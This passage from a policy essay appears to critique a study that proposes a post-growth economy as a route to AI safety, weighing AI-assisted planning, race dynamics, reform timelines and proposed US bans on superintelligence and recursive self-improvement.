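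American food banks have found a way to use prices while still favouring those most in need. Feeding America, a national network, used to offer donated food to whichever food bank its formula ranked as neediest, even if that food bank already had plenty of the same thing. In 2005 it began giving food banks an artificial currency to bid with, and the needier ones get more of it. Canice Prendergast, an economist who helped design the system, described it in 2017. The system addresses the study's criticism that markets favour people with money, while still using prices to show what each food bank lacks, and it does this without AGI.

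Relying on AGI also conflicts with the study's own advice. O'Neill and his co-authors warn that AGI could be a disaster and prefer specialised tools, but a system that understands everyone's needs and plans an economy would not be specialised. They would keep people in charge by letting AI propose policies and citizens vote on them. Voters could choose between a few broad plans, but they couldn't check millions of decisions about production, and the system that wrote the plans would greatly influence the result.

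Timing is also a problem. The study proposes having a post-growth economy in place before AGI arrives, to make AGI safer. That can't happen if the new economy needs AGI to work. This affects the planning idea much more than the case for public services, because universal health care and education already work without AGI.

### If one country gives up growth

Humm (2026) notes in *Building The New Equilibrium Economy* that governments invest in AI to stay internationally competitive. A country that gave up growth on its own might therefore lose the lead to a rival. The race model is partly reassuring, because disaster becomes less likely in it when one of three developers drops out, so leaving can help even if the others stay in the race.

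But that result covers only accidents, and a government may worry more about what a hostile rival would do with AI that works as intended. The objection is therefore strong for the United States and China, but much weaker for countries such as Spain that have no leading AI company to give up.

Giving up growth could also make countries less willing to cooperate. Naudé (2023), in *We Already Live in a Degrowth World*, argues that when the economy stops growing, one group or country can gain only at another's expense. Politics then becomes a fight over shares of the economy, firms defend old markets instead of creating new ones, and tolerance declines. Naudé thinks slow growth has already pushed Western countries in this direction, and notes that Americans' trust in their government fell from 77% in 1964 to 17% in 2019.

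If Naudé is right, a post-growth world would have more of the enmity that makes AI races dangerous. This would be a serious problem for a plan that relies on international laboratories and shared ownership.

But the evidence for it is weak. American output per person almost tripled between 1964 and 2019, so the loss of trust happened in a growing economy. Slow growth in a country that depends on growth is also different from an economy with guaranteed services and shorter hours. People can gain free time, better health or cleaner air without taking them from anyone else. Naudé has a better point about the transition, when governments would have to take income and wealth from people who could no longer expect growth to make up for it.

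### Is there time?

Economic change could also take longer to arrive than AGI, which Metaculus forecasters expect by about 2032. Sweden's experience with worker ownership suggests that reform can be slow. In the 1970s, the trade union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that large companies issue new shares worth a fifth of their profits each year to funds run by workers. In a company earning 10% on its capital, the funds would gain about 2% of the company a year and own half of it after 35 years. Parliament passed a much weaker version in 1983, and a new government abolished it less than a decade later.

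Governments can move much faster in an emergency. In October 2008 Britain arranged over a weekend to take a majority stake in the Royal Bank of Scotland. A government frightened by an AI accident might take over a few laboratories just as quickly. But Britain was trying to rescue its economy, not to change the economy's goals, and the example suggests a country could change who owns its AI companies long before it stopped pursuing growth.

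### A ban in a growing economy

Growth-oriented governments have banned profitable technologies before. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the world economy kept growing. Ozone depletion is now one of only two planetary boundaries that humanity has not crossed.

A post-growth economist could reply that those chemicals were a small business with affordable substitutes, while AI companies are among the most valuable in the world, so politicians who judge success by growth will find them much harder to stop. This is a good argument that pursuing growth makes AI regulation difficult, but it doesn't show that regulation requires a new economy.

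In September 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason magazine reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligence and AI with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. The magazine objected in its headline that the bill would criminalise today's AI. The bill has not become law, and Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

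That narrower ban would block the part of Anthropic's plan that the company thinks it needs to keep up with its rivals, so the AI industry has a strong reason to lobby against it. But anyone who wants to replace the growth economy would have to defeat the same companies, along with most other industries and many voters. If Congress can't pass a ban on self-improving AI, it is very unlikely to adopt the whole post-growth programme in time to make AI safer.
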